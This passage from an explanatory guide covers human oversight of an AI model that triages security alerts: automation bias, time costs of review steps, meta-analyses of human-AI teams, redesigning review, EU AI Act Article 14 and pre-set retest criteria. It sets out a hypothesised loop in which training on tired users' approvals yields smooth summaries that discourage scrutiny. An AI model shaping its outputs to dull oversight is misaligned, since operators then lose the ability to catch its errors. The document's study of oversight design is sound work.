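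After the model makes a serious miss, engineers should first check whether the fault that caused it remains. If it does, restoring operators' trust would increase the harm. If they have fixed it, they can run the old and new versions on the same past alerts and show operators the results for the kind of alert involved in the miss. Lower acceptance is a problem only if operators are now rejecting correct verdicts that they should accept, given the consequences of a mistake.

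### The cost in time and workload

Remedies that slow operators down may do more harm than good. When Bo and colleagues asked people to estimate numbers of beans, those who had to work out the answer implied by the advice spent nearly twice as long on it, relative to the time they spent on their first answer, as those who saw plain advice. Highlighting also took significantly longer. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between their groups, but their participants had only five tasks in an hour and no queue.

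Suppose requiring operators to give their own answer first adds 45 seconds to each alert. For an operator who handles 200 alerts a shift, that adds 2.5 hours. If a needless check takes ten minutes and a miss is 50 times as bad, preventing one miss is worth 500 minutes of operator time. The step is therefore worth its time if it prevents at least three misses every ten shifts.

Applying the step only to the 30 "benign" verdicts that follow an empty log search would take about 23 minutes, so it would need to prevent only one miss every 22 shifts to justify the time. These calculations leave out fatigue and the delay to other alerts, both of which strengthen the case for using such steps selectively.

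### When people and AI together do worse

Even with a good remedy, the operators and model together may perform worse than the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

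People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was largest when the AI was better than the people (g = −0.54). When the people were better than the AI, people with AI did better than either alone (g = 0.46).

The analysis describes a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The bird result also shows that a model less accurate than its operators can still be worth keeping if it is right on some cases they get wrong.

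The average does not apply equally to all the studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect for experiments from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set, again found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, from 171 results).

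AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some of the figures may be wrong. Both analyses also pick the better performer from each experiment's own results. Chance inflates the higher score, which makes the combination look somewhat worse than it is.

Most experiments score ordinary accuracy or quality, which is the larger limitation for monitoring. A team that accepts more needless checks to prevent misses can be less accurate than the model and still do less harm. An organisation should repeat the comparison on its own alerts, using its own estimates of the harm from misses and needless checks.

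People working with an AI sometimes outperform it even when it is better than they are at the task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviews of court cases in which the defendant had not responded. People working alone did worse than the AI on every legal requirement they checked. With the AI's help, they generally did better than either people or the AI alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. Perhaps this is because a reviewer can check each requirement separately against the case file, much as an operator can check a single claim against a log.

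### Redesigning or removing human review

These results support an argument for removing the operator from some decisions. If people make a model's decisions worse, keeping an operator adds cost and may create a false sense of safety. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that calling a system "human in the loop" does not guarantee oversight or better performance, and that the phrase obscures how people and machines decide together.

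In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) agree that much current oversight doesn't work, but they want to redesign it. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" when AI agents carry out many steps and ask a person to approve some of them. Agents produce more material than anyone can review, so people approve requests without reading them closely. People also lose the skills they need to spot errors as they do less of the work themselves.

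They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny. They propose changes to the system, such as asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgment, and changes to the job, such as breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while a system carries it out. They consider better explanations and logs necessary but insufficient to solve the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no display eliminates fatigue. To the objection that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, they reply that nobody has demonstrated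 the advances this would require.

Fatigue and loss of skill are plausible concerns for alert triage, but the evidence is indirect, including developers' accounts of their own work and a study of brain activity during essay writing. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. The experiments by Bo and Ghosh give little reason to expect that added friction alone will improve discrimination. Withholding the model's verdict on a few random alerts would show directly whether a monitoring team is losing skill.

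There are also reasons to keep people involved even where the AI scores higher. In the sleep study, people using the AI typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual awakenings, but they often beat it on the total counts that matter to clinicians. According to the paper, people also cope better with unfamiliar cases, and their oversight supports accountability.

Redesign often means changing which alerts people review. Suppose a model returns 1,000 "benign" verdicts, 5 of them wrong. Operators skim them all, catch one error and needlessly investigate 40 harmless alerts. If ten skims take as long as one full investigation, this work takes about as long as 140 full investigations. The team could instead let the system close 860 alerts automatically and have operators fully investigate the 140 most doubtful. If those include three of the five errors, operators could catch three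 attacks instead of one in about the same time.

This depends on how well the system ranks alerts by uncertainty. If the ranking is no better than chance, the 140 alerts will contain 0.7 errors on average, and skimming everything would catch slightly more. The team should also investigate a random sample of the automatic closures, because the model may not assign high uncertainty to a new kind of attack. The 2026 meta-analysis gives some support to dividing the work, since combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation across studies.

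*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three arrangements for human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, which gives the strongest control but becomes rubber-stamping at high volume. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptions. A person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance, but learns of individual harms late. An organisation can combine these arrangements according to the stakes. It might let the system close routine scanner alerts, have operators decide on alerts about critical servers, and have a supervisor review error rates each month.

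### What the EU AI Act requires

Removing human review may be unlawful for some systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output (automation bias), interpret that output, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

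The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in water and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Under Recital 55, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so a model that only triages network alerts may fall outside the duty.

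Article 14 sets no maximum rate at which operators may accept wrong verdicts. A provider could give operators a general warning about automation bias, but the 200-decision example shows that such a warning may not improve their decisions. Measured acceptance rates for right and wrong verdicts would be stronger evidence of effective oversight.

### Retesting against criteria set in advance

A remedy needs its own test, because operators may improve for other reasons. If managers train the ten operators with the worst scores, those scores will probably rise on the next test even if the training does nothing, since some of the operators were just unlucky the first time. Managers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which operators to train and comparing them with the rest.

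1. Record the fault that the remedy should correct and the measure that should change.
2. Set the acceptance criteria and the date of the decision before anyone sees results.
3. Assign operators at random to the old or new arrangement, or have everyone use both in random order. Training can't be undone, so it requires separate groups.
4. Use new alerts with the same mix of difficulty and error types, and include a group or block without the model.
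5. Report acceptance of right and wrong verdicts separately, for "benign" and "malicious" verdicts, along with time and workload.
6. Repeat the test after a few months and after any major model update.

A test can include trust questions, because asking people to report their trust seems to change their decisions very little. *Adjust for Trust* found overreliance of 34.8% among people who reported their trust and 37.2% among people who didn't. Underreliance was 40.7% and 42.0%, respectively.

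The organisation can set its criteria by comparing how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 "benign" verdicts are wrong, a missed attack is 50 times as bad as a needless check, and a check takes ten minutes. If a new display lowers operators' acceptance of wrong verdicts from 70% to 55%, they catch three more attacks per 1,000 verdicts, which is as good as avoiding 150 needless checks. The display also adds 20 seconds per alert, which over 1,000 alerts takes as long as about 33 checks. That leaves a gain equal to 117 needless checks, so the display is worthwhile if acceptance of right verdicts falls by less than 12 percentage points.

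Managers might leave a margin and adopt criteria such as these for "benign" verdicts:

| Measure | Requirement for adopting the new display |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong verdicts | falls by at least 10 points, with a 95% interval that excludes zero |
| Acceptance of right verdicts | falls by no more than 5 points, with a 95% interval that excludes a fall of 12 |
| Median time per alert | rises by no more than 20 seconds |
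| Total cost of mistakes and time | lower than with the old display, and lower than if operators accepted every verdict |
| Operators' accuracy without the model | no fall of more than 5 points at the repeat test |

"Malicious" verdicts need their own limits, because rejecting a correct one can mean a missed attack. A small team may not have enough data to meet the first requirement even if the display works. The plan should state what happens after an inconclusive result, such as keeping the old display and running one more round with new alerts. Without such a rule, managers could keep testing until the display passed by chance.
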